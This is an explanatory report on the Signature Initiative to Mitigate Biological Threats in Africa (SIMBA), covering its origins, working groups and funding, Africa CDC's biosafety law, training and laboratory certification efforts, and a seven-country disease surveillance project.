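# The Global Partnership's Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa

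## How the initiative began, and how it is run, paid for and reported on

The Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA) coordinates work against dangerous diseases and biological weapons in Africa. Governments that belong to the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction pay for most of the projects. African institutions, above all the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), help shape and run them. Some projects train laboratory staff or equip surveillance centres, while others help governments draft laws or teach police how to investigate a suspicious outbreak. *Ongoing Projects*, the Global Partnership's online list of this work, calls SIMBA a "platform" on which members and African partners align their activities.

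The Group of Eight industrialised countries founded the Global Partnership at their 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. According to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted its creation, and the first projects were mostly in Russia, where members paid for disarmament and nuclear safety. Biosecurity became a higher priority from 2014. Russia has since lost its place in the group, now the G7, and the Partnership has grown to 31 members. The Partnership is voluntary and works largely by matching states that want help with a weapons-related risk to states that can offer money or expertise. The country that chairs the G7 also presides over the Partnership for that year and sets its priorities, so SIMBA needs the support of a new president every January.

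Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, had its own programme in this field before SIMBA existed. The Global Partnership's *Safeguarding health security* dates the launch of Africa CDC's Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative to April 2019.

In that programme's name, biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure to dangerous organisms, or from their accidental release. It fails, for example, when a technician breathes in bacteria because a safety cabinet has a worn filter. Biosecurity means protecting the organisms, and knowledge about them, from theft and deliberate misuse, such as an employee taking a vial from an unlocked freezer. Some measures, such as keeping an accurate inventory of the freezer, serve both purposes, which is one reason donors tend to fund the two together.

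### Why health and security money goes into the same projects

When people start dying of an unknown fever, nobody knows at first whether the germ came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. Before investigators can establish the cause, a clinic has to notice the cases, someone has to carry samples to a laboratory, the laboratory has to identify the organism, and the government has to warn neighbouring countries. A country that does these things badly is therefore vulnerable to natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks alike. The Global Partnership uses this argument in its history of SIMBA, citing COVID-19 and the Ebola epidemics in West Africa (2014–15) and the Democratic Republic of Congo (2018–20).

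Africa already responds to more than 130 outbreaks in an average year, according to *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*, by Yenew Kebede of Africa CDC and Wilmot James of Brown University's Pandemic Center. Preparedness is weak by the available measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, cites the 2021 Global Health Security Index in its *Terms of Reference* (2022). Sub-Saharan Africa scored 19.8 out of 100 on the index for preventing the emergence or release of pathogens, compared with a world average of 28.4.

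Better laboratories also bring security risks, because they hold more dangerous material and employ more people who know how to handle it. According to Wilton Park's *Operationalizing the Signature Initiative to Mitigate Deliberate Biological Threats in Africa* (2022), participants at a November 2022 meeting on SIMBA acknowledged that Africa needs its own research and manufacture of vaccines and treatments, but that these also create openings for accident and misuse. A donor who builds up diagnostic capacity for health reasons therefore has a security reason to pay for locks and inventory controls too.

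The same participants noted, however, that recognising a possibly deliberate event takes specialised technology and expertise beyond what routine disease surveillance requires. They also agreed that SIMBA is mainly about reducing threats, and that much of the "One Health" agenda, which treats human, animal and environmental health as a single problem, falls outside it. In practice that boundary is hard to draw, because a sequencing machine bought to track influenza would also help to trace an attack, and a donor can truthfully describe it as spending on either health or threat reduction.

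### From Canada's proposal to the Berlin pledge

Canada had proposed the initiative by November 2020, when Wilton Park, a conference agency of the British Foreign Office, held a virtual meeting to help develop it and give African partners an early say. Members of the Partnership, international organisations and Africa CDC took part. According to the Partnership, which was a sponsor of the meeting and so not an independent source, they broadly agreed on the idea and the type of work it should cover. The meeting was followed by sub-working groups to identify specific projects and an informal "Dialogue Partnership" between the Global Partnership and Africa CDC.

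Britain took over the presidency in 2021 and chose to concentrate on reducing the production and use of highly enriched uranium and on the signature initiative. In the Global Partnership's *A Message from the United Kingdom as Incoming GP President* (2021), Britain described the initiative as "proposed by Canada" and promised to support and promote it. It presented the initiative as a continuation of the G7's Beyond Ebola Agenda of 2015.

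From 8 to 12 November 2021, Africa CDC, the Canadian and British governments and representatives of the South African government held a virtual conference on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It was aimed at parliamentarians and other decision-makers, because biosafety rules need legislation and laboratories need money from national budgets. The Global Partnership's *Principles for Strengthening Biological Security in Africa* (2021), which came out of the conference, states that Africa CDC and the Partnership "have launched" the initiative. Wilton Park later called the conference the "virtual launch". It is safest to say that the initiative had launched by November 2021, since "have launched" could also refer to a somewhat earlier start.

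The conference text has six principles, which in shortened form ask governments and their partners to:

1. adopt, enforce and pay for comprehensive laws on biosafety, biosecurity and biological non-proliferation, with Africa CDC's proposed legal framework as a guide;
2. maintain national bodies that promote responsible conduct in the life sciences and, where necessary, enforce it, including by prosecuting misuse;
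3. build laboratory capacity that lasts, through regional facilities for maintaining and calibrating equipment, designs suited to poor settings, professional certification, and resources for Africa CDC itself;
4. develop early warning and disease surveillance, and share what they find in good time;
5. build biosafety and biosecurity into the response to outbreaks, and where possible consolidate and reduce stocks of hazardous samples;
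6. cooperate across sectors and borders, including with the World Health Organization (WHO), the world bodies for animal health and for food and agriculture, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

The fifth principle is the least obvious. A large outbreak leaves thousands of patient samples, often in laboratories not meant to store them, and each could infect someone or be stolen. The principles include no funding amounts or deadlines, and the organisers offered them only as guidance for future efforts.

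Germany held the Global Partnership's presidency in 2022 and expanded SIMBA, which already existed. Kelsey Davenport (2022), in *Germany Prioritizes Biosecurity for Global Partnership*, reported that the German official Rüdiger Bohn called the initiative, then under British and Canadian co-chairs, a "key asset" that Germany would continue to prioritise. Bohn also wanted the Partnership to look at biological risks in other regions. At the end of Germany's term, the German team wrote in the Global Partnership's *End of Year Reflections from Germany* (2022) that it had "continued the valuable work" of the initiative and co-chaired two of its four working groups.

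Germany's main contribution was a joint political commitment. Members met in Berlin from 5 to 7 October 2022 and on the last day issued the Global Partnership's *Declaration on Biological Security* (2022), which has eight lines of action. Most concern the wider field: strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, monitoring new biotechnology, supporting the UN mechanism that investigates alleged attacks, and condemning Russian disinformation about threat reduction work. In the sixth, which deals with SIMBA, members pledged "to intensify our work based on the Initiative's four pillars", but they committed no money and set no timetable. The declaration was issued on behalf of 28 countries and the European Union. None of the countries is African, which helps to explain why the Partnership puts so much weight on Africa CDC's role, since an initiative for Africa endorsed only by donors would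 be hard to defend as a partnership.

The Partnership then had to put its plans into practice. Britain had hosted a conference called Turning Commitments into Action in April 2022, and on 3–5 November members and African experts met in South Africa. Wilton Park's report suggests that participants at the second meeting were impatient. The rapporteur wrote that further statements and declarations "are not required at this stage", and that Africa would have to lead, with the Partnership supporting it. Participants also wanted to approach Japan, the president for 2023, to keep SIMBA a top priority. They thought this necessary only a month after the Berlin pledge, which suggests they doubted that a declaration would bind the next presidency.

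### Pillars, working groups and the Berlin office

SIMBA has four thematic pillars, and the sections that follow draw on all of them:

- biosafety and biosecurity;
- national frameworks, meaning laws and the bodies that apply them;
- surveillance and epidemic intelligence, the early detection of outbreaks and the analysis of reports about them;
- non-proliferation, the prevention of the spread and use of biological weapons.

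At first each pillar had its own sub-working group, with one co-chair from the Partnership and one from Africa. Kebede and James wrote their article as co-chairs of the groups on biosafety and biosecurity and on national frameworks. The Global Partnership's *Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)* describes the current arrangement, which keeps the four pillars (the second is now called "national governance structures") but has only two working groups, Biosecurity and Biosurveillance, and Non-Proliferation and Enforcement. These groups are meant to connect experts and identify projects. Neither is named for national law, as one of the earlier groups was, although the November 2021 conference put legislation first among its principles.

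The Partnership's Biological Security Working Group sits above these groups and covers the whole world. The Global Partnership's *Biological Security* lists Portugal as a co-chair and Africa CDC, through Kebede, as a "friend of the chair". This position gives an outside partner a seat in a body whose members are donor governments.

A SIMBA Coordination Unit at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute in Berlin, handles enquiries from possible contributors and collects additions to the project list. It is separate from the Coordination Unit that Canada set up in 2025 for the Partnership as a whole. Canada said in its outgoing message as president that the Partnership-wide unit would provide continuity as presidencies rotate (Global Partnership, 2025).

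The Partnership has also published terms of reference for SIMBA. The accompanying overview describes shared aims and invites contributions, but sets no minimum payment or quota of projects for members. This is consistent with the Partnership's voluntary nature, since a member that does nothing for SIMBA loses little except influence.

### Who pays

Each member of the Partnership finances its own SIMBA projects, usually by signing an agreement with whoever will carry out the work, and then presents them as contributions to the initiative. None of the Partnership's public descriptions of SIMBA mentions a common fund. Members can use the SIMBA label loosely. An entry for 2025–26 in *Grants and Contributions*, the spending register of Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, describes a project "in support of" SIMBA with expected results in Southeast Asia as well as Africa.

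Running a project abroad may take a small donor more staff time than its contribution justifies. Canada therefore offers what it calls a piggybacking mechanism, in which the donor gives its money to Canada, and Canada passes it on to the organisation doing the work and manages the agreement. Canadian officials repeated the offer at the November 2022 meeting, where the organisers were also looking for co-investors for SIMBA projects at Africa CDC and WHO. Both efforts suggest that there is no central fund. Wilton Park's account mentions no donor that had used the mechanism. Participants at the meeting also stressed that donors could contribute expertise.

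Canada appears to pay the largest share. Kebede and James write that SIMBA has had support "in large part" from the Canadian government. Canada is also a responsible member for six of the nine projects on the Partnership's list, and the only one for three. Britain is listed for three projects, always alongside Canada, Italy for two, and the United States, Portugal, Norway and Finland for one each. The list gives no amounts, so these counts are only a rough guide to funding. The Global Partnership's news archive records a Canadian announcement of $14 million for SIMBA in November 2023.

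That figure is small compared with the need. Wilton Park's report cites an estimate of US$3 billion to set up a continent-wide surveillance network and about US$700 million a year to run it. The money Canada announced would cover about a week of the running costs. The comparison shows why SIMBA's organisers talk so much about attracting other investors, although nobody has proposed that SIMBA should pay for such a network.

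Heavy dependence on a few countries is a weakness of the whole Partnership. Chatham House, a London policy institute, completed the first independent evaluation of the Partnership in February 2026, with money from the Canadian and British programmes that also fund much of SIMBA. According to the Global Partnership's summary, the evaluators warned that concentrated funding and leadership, reliance on individual champions and passive membership put the body's resilience at risk, and they found limited continuity between presidencies. SIMBA closely fits this description. If Canada cut its threat reduction budget, most of the listed projects would lose a sponsor and the piggybacking arrangement would lose its manager.

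It is harder to establish whether the United States has pulled back since 2025. The project list still names it as a supporter of work on the Biological Weapons Convention that runs from 2022 to 2026. The Global Partnership's *SIMBA Project Updates* (April 2026) lists the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency among the funders of a five-year police training programme run by INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Both commitments predate 2025, so they don't show new American funding. Of the two project phases on the list that began in 2025, Finland sponsors one, and Canada and Britain sponsor the other. The Partnership's pages show no American sponsor for the earlier phases of either project, so the lack of one now is weak evidence of a withdrawal.

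France, the president for 2026, has focused on the Partnership as an institution. *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026) lists three objectives: sound governance and strategy, engagement with new countries and organisations, and better communication about the group's work. Unlike the objectives set under Britain and Germany, these do not name Africa or biological threats. Members did recommit to SIMBA in 2025, under Canada's presidency.

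### What the public can see

The Partnership's main accounting document is its Programming Annex, a yearly compilation of the projects that members choose to report. The Global Partnership's *GP Annex* gives these totals, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological work in every region:

| Year | Projects | Approximate value (US$) | Members reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 295 | 1.1 billion | 18 |
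| 2019 | 182 | 534 million | not given |
| 2020 | 245 | 669 million | 14 |
| 2021 | 181 | 477 million | 10 |
| 2022 | 282 | 2.1 billion | 17 |
| 2023 | 319 | 2 billion | 25 |
| 2024 | 424 | 1.92 billion | 18 |
| 2025 | 344 | 3.13 billion | 15 |

The number of reporting members has ranged from 10 to 25, so changes in the total partly reflect which members reported. Fewer than half of the 31 members reported in 2025. According to Davenport's breakdown of that year's annex, nearly half of the 344 projects were in nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 in biological security and 56 in chemical security. The headline totals do not include a separate figure for SIMBA, and the US$3.13 billion does not show how much reached African laboratories.

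SIMBA itself has an online project list, which covers work from 2025 onwards. The Partnership states there that it cannot guarantee the list is complete and that "countless projects" fall within the initiative's themes. SIMBA also has periodic updates, including large batches in April and July 2026. In much of their content, organisations report on their own work. For example, the International Federation of Biosafety Associations uses its April entry to announce a renewed Canadian grant and thank the Canadian government for it. The updates also cover a wide range of activities, and the April batch includes a European Union workshop on Gabon's food safety laws.

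These updates report, for example, that 18 people attended a course in Addis Ababa and that two laboratories received computing equipment. It is much harder to tell from them whether a country has become better at what the course taught, because that takes a baseline and a repeated measurement. People involved with SIMBA saw this gap early. In March 2022 the Nuclear Threat Initiative sought a consultant to design a monitoring framework and public dashboard for Africa CDC's own programme, with one to three indicators for each area of work. SIMBA was to be a source of data on what donors had committed. At the November 2022 meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered to help develop performance metrics for SIMBA's third and fourth pillars, surveillance and non-proliferation. No such metrics appear in SIMBA's overview, project list or 2026 updates.

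### Older projects under a newer name

SIMBA has no agreed metrics, so its size depends on which projects one counts, and several of them are older than the initiative. Kebede and James, two of its leaders, write that SIMBA has "mostly driven" Africa CDC's biosafety programme since 2018, which is two years before the conference that helped to design SIMBA. Canadian support for the programme may well go back that far, but in that case the credit belongs to Canada, because SIMBA, the coordinating arrangement, came later.

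Finland's whole project in Tanzania is on the SIMBA list, although it began about seven years before SIMBA did. The Finnish Centre for Military Medicine and Tanzania's veterinary laboratory authority started working together in 2014. Over two phases, which ended in 2024, they equipped five regional veterinary laboratories for quantitative PCR, a test that detects a germ's genetic material and measures how much is present, and trained the staff in diagnostics, biosafety and biosecurity. The Partnership does not say which of the five laboratories were working before 2021. A third phase, from 2025 to 2028, is meant to add a mobile laboratory for remote areas. This phase can more reasonably be counted as SIMBA work because it began after the launch, but it continues a relationship that Finland and Tanzania had built by themselves.

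The West African laboratory programme PROALAB is larger and its connection to SIMBA is looser. The West African Health Organization, the health agency of the regional bloc ECOWAS, has run it since 2018 with money from KfW, Germany's state development bank. It features in the July 2026 batch of updates, which opens with the Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences* (2026). The results there are substantial:

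- PROALAB supports 25 reference laboratories in nine countries and plans to expand to as many as 33. (Another article in the same batch already puts the network at 33.)
- It has bought equipment, reagents and supplies worth more than €20 million, and has also paid for renovations, solar power and incinerators.
- Nine of its laboratories have gained accreditation to international quality standards.
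- In 2021 it set up a network of biosafety specialists from all 15 ECOWAS states. It has since supported four regional training programmes in managing biological risks, and has certified 55 people from 13 countries in handling infectious waste.

The stated link to SIMBA is that this approach "closely aligns" with the initiative's objectives, which is probably true but would also be true of almost any competent laboratory programme in Africa. SIMBA's own project list doesn't include PROALAB, and the other July article about PROALAB mentions SIMBA separately, as one of several efforts in the same field. Whether PROALAB is counted as part of SIMBA makes a large difference to the accounts, because PROALAB's equipment and supplies alone cost more than the $14 million that Canada announced for SIMBA in 2023.

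The Partnership argues that SIMBA is useful because aligned projects avoid duplication and achieve more than separate ones. Crediting the initiative with part of PROALAB or of the Finnish project would require an example of something that changed because of the alignment, such as two donors merging their courses or one leaving the support of a laboratory to the other. PROALAB offers examples of this kind. It ran its waste training with an Africa CDC centre of excellence at the Institut Pasteur in Dakar, and it shares training on incinerators with an EU-funded project. The July article does not say whether SIMBA helped bring these partners together.

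## Making laboratories safer and training the people who run them

Africa CDC's Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative, the main laboratory programme under SIMBA, began when biosafety and biosecurity systems in Africa were weak. In Joint External Evaluations, the voluntary reviews in which WHO and outside experts score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health threats, African countries averaged 32% for biosafety in 2018. Kebede and James cite this figure and report that, in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, 66% of African Union states had no biosafety policy and 81% had no biosecurity policy. Almost none had a system for overseeing dual-use research, which is legitimate science that someone could also use to cause harm.

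The programme has five objectives:

1. write a model law on biosafety and biosecurity and help states adopt it;
2. set up technical working groups for each region and for the continent;
3. train and certify biosafety specialists;
4. set standards for institutions that handle the most dangerous organisms and toxins, and certify those that meet them;
5. help national public health institutes and reference laboratories build these practices into their daily work.

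Africa CDC pursued these goals through a plan for 2021–2025. Canada put C$5 million into the plan, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s flagship initiatives to support its partnership with Africa*. The work covered 55 countries, and Africa CDC meant to assign five people to it but had two.

Most of the detail on results comes from Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*. Between April and June 2025, the evaluators surveyed, interviewed or held focus groups with 297 people in 53 countries. Africa CDC reviewed the evaluators' questionnaires and drafts, and nearly two-thirds of the respondents came from ministries, regulators and national laboratories, the kind of bodies the programme is meant to help. The evaluation is therefore not independent, and its criticisms are more credible than its praise.

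### How many states have adopted the model law

The model law is a template covering who is in charge, national standards, the risk that each organism poses, requirements for laboratories, staff training, and the transfer, storage and disposal of dangerous material. The African Union's technical committee on health adopted it in June 2022, and heads of state endorsed it a month later. It has no force in a country until the country writes it into its own legislation. Lawyers first compare existing statutes with the template and list the gaps. The government then agrees a roadmap, turns it into a detailed plan and drafts a bill.

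Kebede and James wrote in early 2025 that 12 states had adopted the model law, but other counts from that year are lower. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine, which runs the programme with Africa CDC, reported that in April Zimbabwe became only the sixth state to officially begin the process (*Zimbabwe Joins Continental Effort to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity Legal Frameworks*, 2025). By the middle of the year the evaluators counted eight states that had begun. Seven of them had a roadmap and two had a plan, against a target of 12 for each. In July an Africa CDC official told veterinary laboratory staff that seven countries had completed adoption (Masuku, *Africa CDC Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative*, 2025), but that figure matches the number of roadmaps and may be a count of those instead.

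The number 12 appears twice in the evaluation, as the target for roadmaps and as the number of countries that had used the model as a benchmark when revising their laws. The co-chairs may have meant the second group. It is safer to say that eight states have started, and only two have reached the early stages of adoption itself, according to Africa CDC's own summary of achievements.

Governments often get stuck on who should be in charge. One official told the evaluators that responsibility could fall to the health ministry, the defence ministry or the vice president's office. Zimbabwe asked for help in 2023. It brought together lawyers from parliament and the health, agriculture and defence ministries, then set up a task force to merge scattered rules into a single statute, which will still need approval from the cabinet or the president. Africa CDC generally waited for governments to request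 assistance, which the evaluators called a major limitation. *Domestication of the African regional biosafety and biosecurity legislative framework*, by Mutesi, Maruta and colleagues, covers the first four countries to start, but it is not an independent assessment because Talkmore Maruta directs ASLM's programmes.

The regional working groups have done better against their targets. All five have been set up, and by 2025 they had met 100 times, 25 of them in person, as planned. Officials from health, agriculture, the environment and security used the meetings to review the model law and the certification standards. Some countries have set up similar groups at home, and Zambia has one in each of its ten provinces. Members were less sure what the regional meetings achieved. One complained that they lacked clear agendas and action points, and another described joint research as "almost zero".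 Many members are unpaid, and some groups meet only when a donor covers the cost.

### Certifying specialists

Training has grown faster than any other part of the programme. Candidates choose one of four specialities: general management of biological risks, infectious waste, the maintenance of high-containment laboratories, or biological safety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures that keep airborne germs away from the person working at them. Level 1 is a taught course. Level 2 adds practical work and an assessment in the field, and level 3 requires expert experience.

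Kebede and James reported more than 200 certified experts. By mid-2025, Africa CDC counted 315 people who had completed level 1 and 45 who had begun level 2. The latest figure, from Ngailo (2026) in *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security*, is more than 650 people trained and certified since 2022, roughly double the total about a year earlier. Ngailo does not break this figure down by level or speciality, so some of the rise could come from people who hold more than one certificate. The courses on cabinets and high containment started late because their curricula were not ready, although the evaluators described these skills as in critically short supply in Africa.

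Regional centres of excellence do most of the teaching. They also mentor level 2 candidates, train the assessors who inspect laboratories, and keep a pool of specialists whom other countries can call on. Africa CDC has designated three:

- South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD) in Johannesburg, for Southern Africa;
- a centre in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, for Eastern Africa;
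- the Institut Pasteur in Dakar, Senegal, for Western Africa.

In early 2025, Africa CDC was still assessing candidates for North and Central Africa. People in those regions have waited longer for training, and French, Portuguese and Arabic speakers have received less of it because materials and trainers in their languages are scarce.

NICD was the first of the three, and it already did the kind of work the courses teach. In 2023, according to the Global Partnership, it administered the permits for 953 transfers involving 41,182 biological samples between South Africa and 62 other countries. Canada gave the institute C$4 million for 2023–2025 to establish the centre. *Supporting efforts for sustainable peace and security in Africa* (Government of Canada, 2023) lists the grant as part of a C$14.86 million package announced that November. SIMBA projects received C$8.9 million of the package,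 and the rest paid for other work, such as human rights monitoring in Ethiopia. The Partnership's news archive gives a figure of $14 million for SIMBA, which is probably the whole package. If so, it overstates SIMBA's share by more than half.

It is much harder to establish whether the courses make laboratories safer. A member of the committee that examines and certifies the trainees told the evaluators that "there is no evidence" yet, because someone would have to visit people at work and check. The programme also had not collected formal test results from before and after its courses. The only other evidence is the survey, and its results are difficult to reconcile. Some 86% of respondents reported that training had improved practices at their institution, but only 36% reported better knowledge and skills, and 21% had applied what they learned extensively. The evaluation also gives two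 different figures, 61% and 11%, for the share whose institutions fully supported them in using the training.

Individual accounts are more useful than these percentages. Former trainees described rewriting waste plans, carrying out risk assessments and teaching colleagues, and one persuaded an employer to pay for others to take the certificate. Actions like these could plausibly make laboratories safer, but nobody has counted how many trainees take them, and the people who volunteer such stories are likely to be the most enthusiastic.

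### Certifying laboratories, and paying for repairs

Africa CDC also certifies institutions, because a trained technician can do little about poor ventilation or unsecured doors. A laboratory applies by submitting its floor plan, audits and procedures. Assessors then visit, usually for two days, and score it against a checklist of minimum standards. The laboratory can respond to their findings with further evidence before it receives a rating of up to five stars.

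Africa CDC aimed to certify 15 laboratories by 2025 but certified three or four. The evaluation gives both numbers because one laboratory had passed its assessment but may still have been waiting for its certificate. Masuku gave the number as four in July 2025. The programme had trained 45 assessors from 21 countries, but assessors were scarce in some parts of Africa and the programme struggled to retain them. It had also trained 83 people from 35 countries to prepare their own laboratories for certification. Poor buildings held some applicants back, and paperwork was slow. The Uganda Virus Research Institute, the first laboratory to pass, expected its certificate by September 2024 and received it in late April 2025.

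The Noguchi Memorial Institute in Ghana first received three stars. Its jointed floor did not match the checklist, but the institute sent documents from its contractor explaining that the floor followed a Japanese earthquake-resistant design. This and other evidence raised its rating to four stars. Such flexibility makes sense when a building is safe in an unusual way, but it relies heavily on the assessors' judgement, and several assessors considered two days too short to assess a high-containment laboratory.

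The checklist may have had more influence outside the official scheme. One survey respondent reported that Ethiopia had adapted it for laboratories that handle moderate-risk organisms and had certified 16 of them. If so, Ethiopia alone has certified several times as many laboratories as the continental programme, although to a lower level of containment.

The fifth objective, support for national laboratories, fell furthest short. Africa CDC developed a six-day course for trainers and delivered it in 12 countries, to 20 people in each. But it carried out none of the 10 infrastructure upgrades it had planned by 2025 because it had no money for them, and it missed its target for certifying equipment for the same reason. One respondent explained that many laboratories cannot afford to have their safety cabinets tested and must wait for a donor, so staff keep working at untested cabinets. Certifying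 more staff in such a laboratory may do little to reduce the danger to them.

A separate pilot could produce better evidence on how laboratories are managed. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is helping 14 laboratories, five of them in Africa, to apply ISO 35001. Under this international standard, an institution runs biosafety as a management system: it identifies hazards, assigns responsibility for controlling them, checks whether the controls work and corrects those that don't. According to the Global Partnership, the pilot began with a workshop at NICD on 30 March 2026 and will last about 12 months, so final results are unlikely before spring 2027. CEPI also paid for a biosecurity course in Kinshasa in February 2026, which will be followed by visits to each participating laboratory. Africa CDC's own trainees have often lacked such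 follow-up.

### A degree, a women's network and courses in Portuguese

Short courses depend on continued donor funding, whereas a university can produce graduates every year. Masinde Muliro University of Science and Technology in Kenya offers a four-year degree in biosafety and biosecurity, which the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) describes as the world's first undergraduate degree of its kind. In 2026, six of its students took placements in Tanzania, where they learned how laboratories process infectious samples and keep track of stored organisms. In June they attended a workshop in Arusha on managing sample collections, and the organisers planned further mentoring at a hospital laboratory in Dar es Salaam.

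The only student figure in the Global Partnership's updates is six placements, with no totals for enrolment or graduates. IFBA called the degree new in December 2023, and an IFBA staff member was teaching a third-year course at the university in April 2026, so the programme has probably produced few graduates so far, if any. The evaluators found that most African governments had no formal place for certified biosafety staff in their career structures, and graduates with this specialised degree could face the same problem.

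Canada gave C$671,358 for IFBA's earlier workforce projects and a risk assessment tool for laboratories, covering May 2022 to March 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Addressing the Human Elements of Sustainable Biosecurity & Biosafety Capacity in Africa* (2022). A new grant of C$1,828,914 runs from February 2026 to May 2028 and supports the degree and a women's network, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Biothreat Reduction through Capacity Building for Sustainable and Inclusive Biosecurity* (2026). Some of its expected results concern inclusion in biosecurity around the world, so not all of the money is for Africa.

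The network began with a workshop in Cape Town on 12 December 2023. IFBA's *Women's Network for the Global Partnership's Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats* justifies it on the grounds that fair treatment of women matters for good technical practice and a lasting workforce, and that formal qualifications help women to be taken seriously. Participants planned advocacy videos in the African Union's languages, mentoring, support for girls who enrol in the Kenyan degree, and a tool for measuring progress. Canada provided C$540,736 to establish the network. The founding document contains plans but no results, and the renewed grant shows that Canada wants the work to continue, not that more women now hold senior posts.

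SIMBA-Luso, the project for Portuguese-speaking countries, addresses a gap that evaluators found in the main programme. One respondent said there were no regional experts who spoke Portuguese or Arabic, and that it had been hard to assess Portuguese-speaking applicants. With C$342,494 from Canada, the project is producing training materials in Portuguese and holding workshops. At a workshop in Maputo, Mozambique, from 24 to 27 March 2026, people from health, defence, agriculture and universities studied risk management and the safe transport of infectious samples, then practised coordinating their response to biological threats in a tabletop exercise. Participants asked for national roadmaps for coordination between ministries. The fairly small grant is a sensible use of money, because people don't benefit from a course they cannot follow. However, the project has published no measure of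 what the participants learned.

### What the scores show, and SIMBA's part in them

Africa CDC's plan had two overall measures of success, and they moved by very different amounts:

| Measure | 2021 | 2025 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| States scoring at least 3 out of 5 for both biosafety and biosecurity in a Joint External Evaluation | 3 | 5 | 55 |
| States reporting at least level 3 for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity in their annual self-assessment | 16 | 29 | 55 |

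Governments score themselves on the second measure, and their scores may be too high. The first uses outside reviewers, but the reviews are voluntary and infrequent, so it misses any improvement since a country's last review. The actual improvement could be somewhere between the two figures. Even if the larger rise is accurate, its cause is unclear, because there is no comparison with countries that received less help, and COVID-19 gave every government a reason to spend on laboratories in the same years.

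Kebede and James argue that SIMBA has been the main force behind the programme and has improved countries' scores. Their evidence for the improvement is unpublished data showing a 20% increase in Nigeria. They don't explain whether the score rose by 20 percentage points or by a fifth, or whether it measures biosafety or Nigeria's overall preparedness. The figure is weak evidence until someone publishes the data. Both authors also had leading roles in SIMBA, and Kebede heads the Africa CDC department responsible for laboratories.

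Kebede and James give a better example from Rwanda. When Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, broke out there in 2024, organisers quickly arranged training in biosafety and sample transport using the existing curriculum, and experts the programme had trained went to help. Without the programme, someone would have had to write the course and find teachers during the emergency. This is a specific benefit with a believable mechanism. The example would be stronger if it included the number of trainers and some record of what changed, such as infections among laboratory staff before and after the trainers arrived. Kebede and James also mention the low number of deaths in Rwanda, which is weak evidence for the training because treatment and early detection affect deaths too.

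Canada has a good claim to have driven the programme. Its grants for the two Africa CDC plans, the South African centre, the IFBA projects and SIMBA-Luso add up to nearly C$20 million, if none of the announcements overlap. But the evaluation also lists the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the World Bank as supporters, without dividing the results among them. The co-chairs' starting date of 2018 is also too early for SIMBA itself. A Canadian official reversed the relationship in ASLM's *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats* (2025), calling the programme "a key contribution to SIMBA". The evidence supports the claim that Canadian money, later under the SIMBA name, made much of this work possible, but it does not show whether coordination among donors had any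 additional effect.

Money was also the main worry when African governments, the regional centres and donors met in Addis Ababa on 27–28 May 2025 to review the five years. According to Masuku's summary, adoption of the law had lagged, participants valued the training but follow-up was inconsistent, and sustainability was the largest unresolved problem. A few countries now have budget lines for biosafety, but most still depend on donors, so the next plan is meant to help governments take over more of the cost.

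Africa CDC launched that plan, for 2026–2030, at a 2026 conference in Kuala Lumpur. Its seven priority areas are governance, workforce, laboratory systems, law, partnerships, innovation and sustainable financing. It also covers newer risks from biotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberattacks on laboratories. Ngailo's account of the launch includes no numerical targets, so it is not yet clear how many laws or certified laboratories would count as success by 2030.

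Canada is paying ASLM C$7.5 million from February 2025 to March 2028 to help Africa CDC develop and deliver its strategic plan. Global Affairs Canada's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Capacity Building at the Africa Centres for Disease Control* (2025) names the Global Health Security Index as the project's measure of better coordination among African states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the programme's supporters, helped develop that index.

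## Detecting outbreaks in seven countries

SIMBA's main surveillance project is the Health Security Partnership to Strengthen Disease Surveillance in Africa. It began in 2023 in The Gambia, Mali, Morocco, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia. Rwanda joined for the second phase, which runs from 2025 to 2028. WHO, Africa CDC and the Robert Koch Institute run the project together.

### Who does the work and who pays

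WHO works through its regional offices and its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, a Berlin centre that helps countries spot outbreaks early. In the Hub's *July update* (2025), Geoffrey Namara, who leads the project there, described the project's core as getting each country's health and security sectors to work together. Africa CDC lobbies governments for support, drafts regional frameworks for monitoring the most dangerous organisms, and coordinates surveillance based on reports and rumours. The Robert Koch Institute supplies specialists. In phase one it helped Morocco, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia with epidemic intelligence and genetic sequencing, and it still leads the sequencing work.

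Canada funded phase one through two agreements signed in early 2023, C$3,722,012 with WHO and C$1,274,488 with ASLM, Africa CDC's partner in the laboratory programme. That November, the Government of Canada announced the project as C$4.9 million for WHO and Africa CDC, and said the project would also help establish an African node of the Berlin hub. The partners' later accounts of their work do not mention such a node.

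Britain joined Canada as a funder in phase two, according to the partners' May 2025 press release on allAfrica, *WHO, Africa CDC and RKI Expand Unique Partnership to Strengthen Collaborative Surveillance*. The release gives no budget for the new phase.

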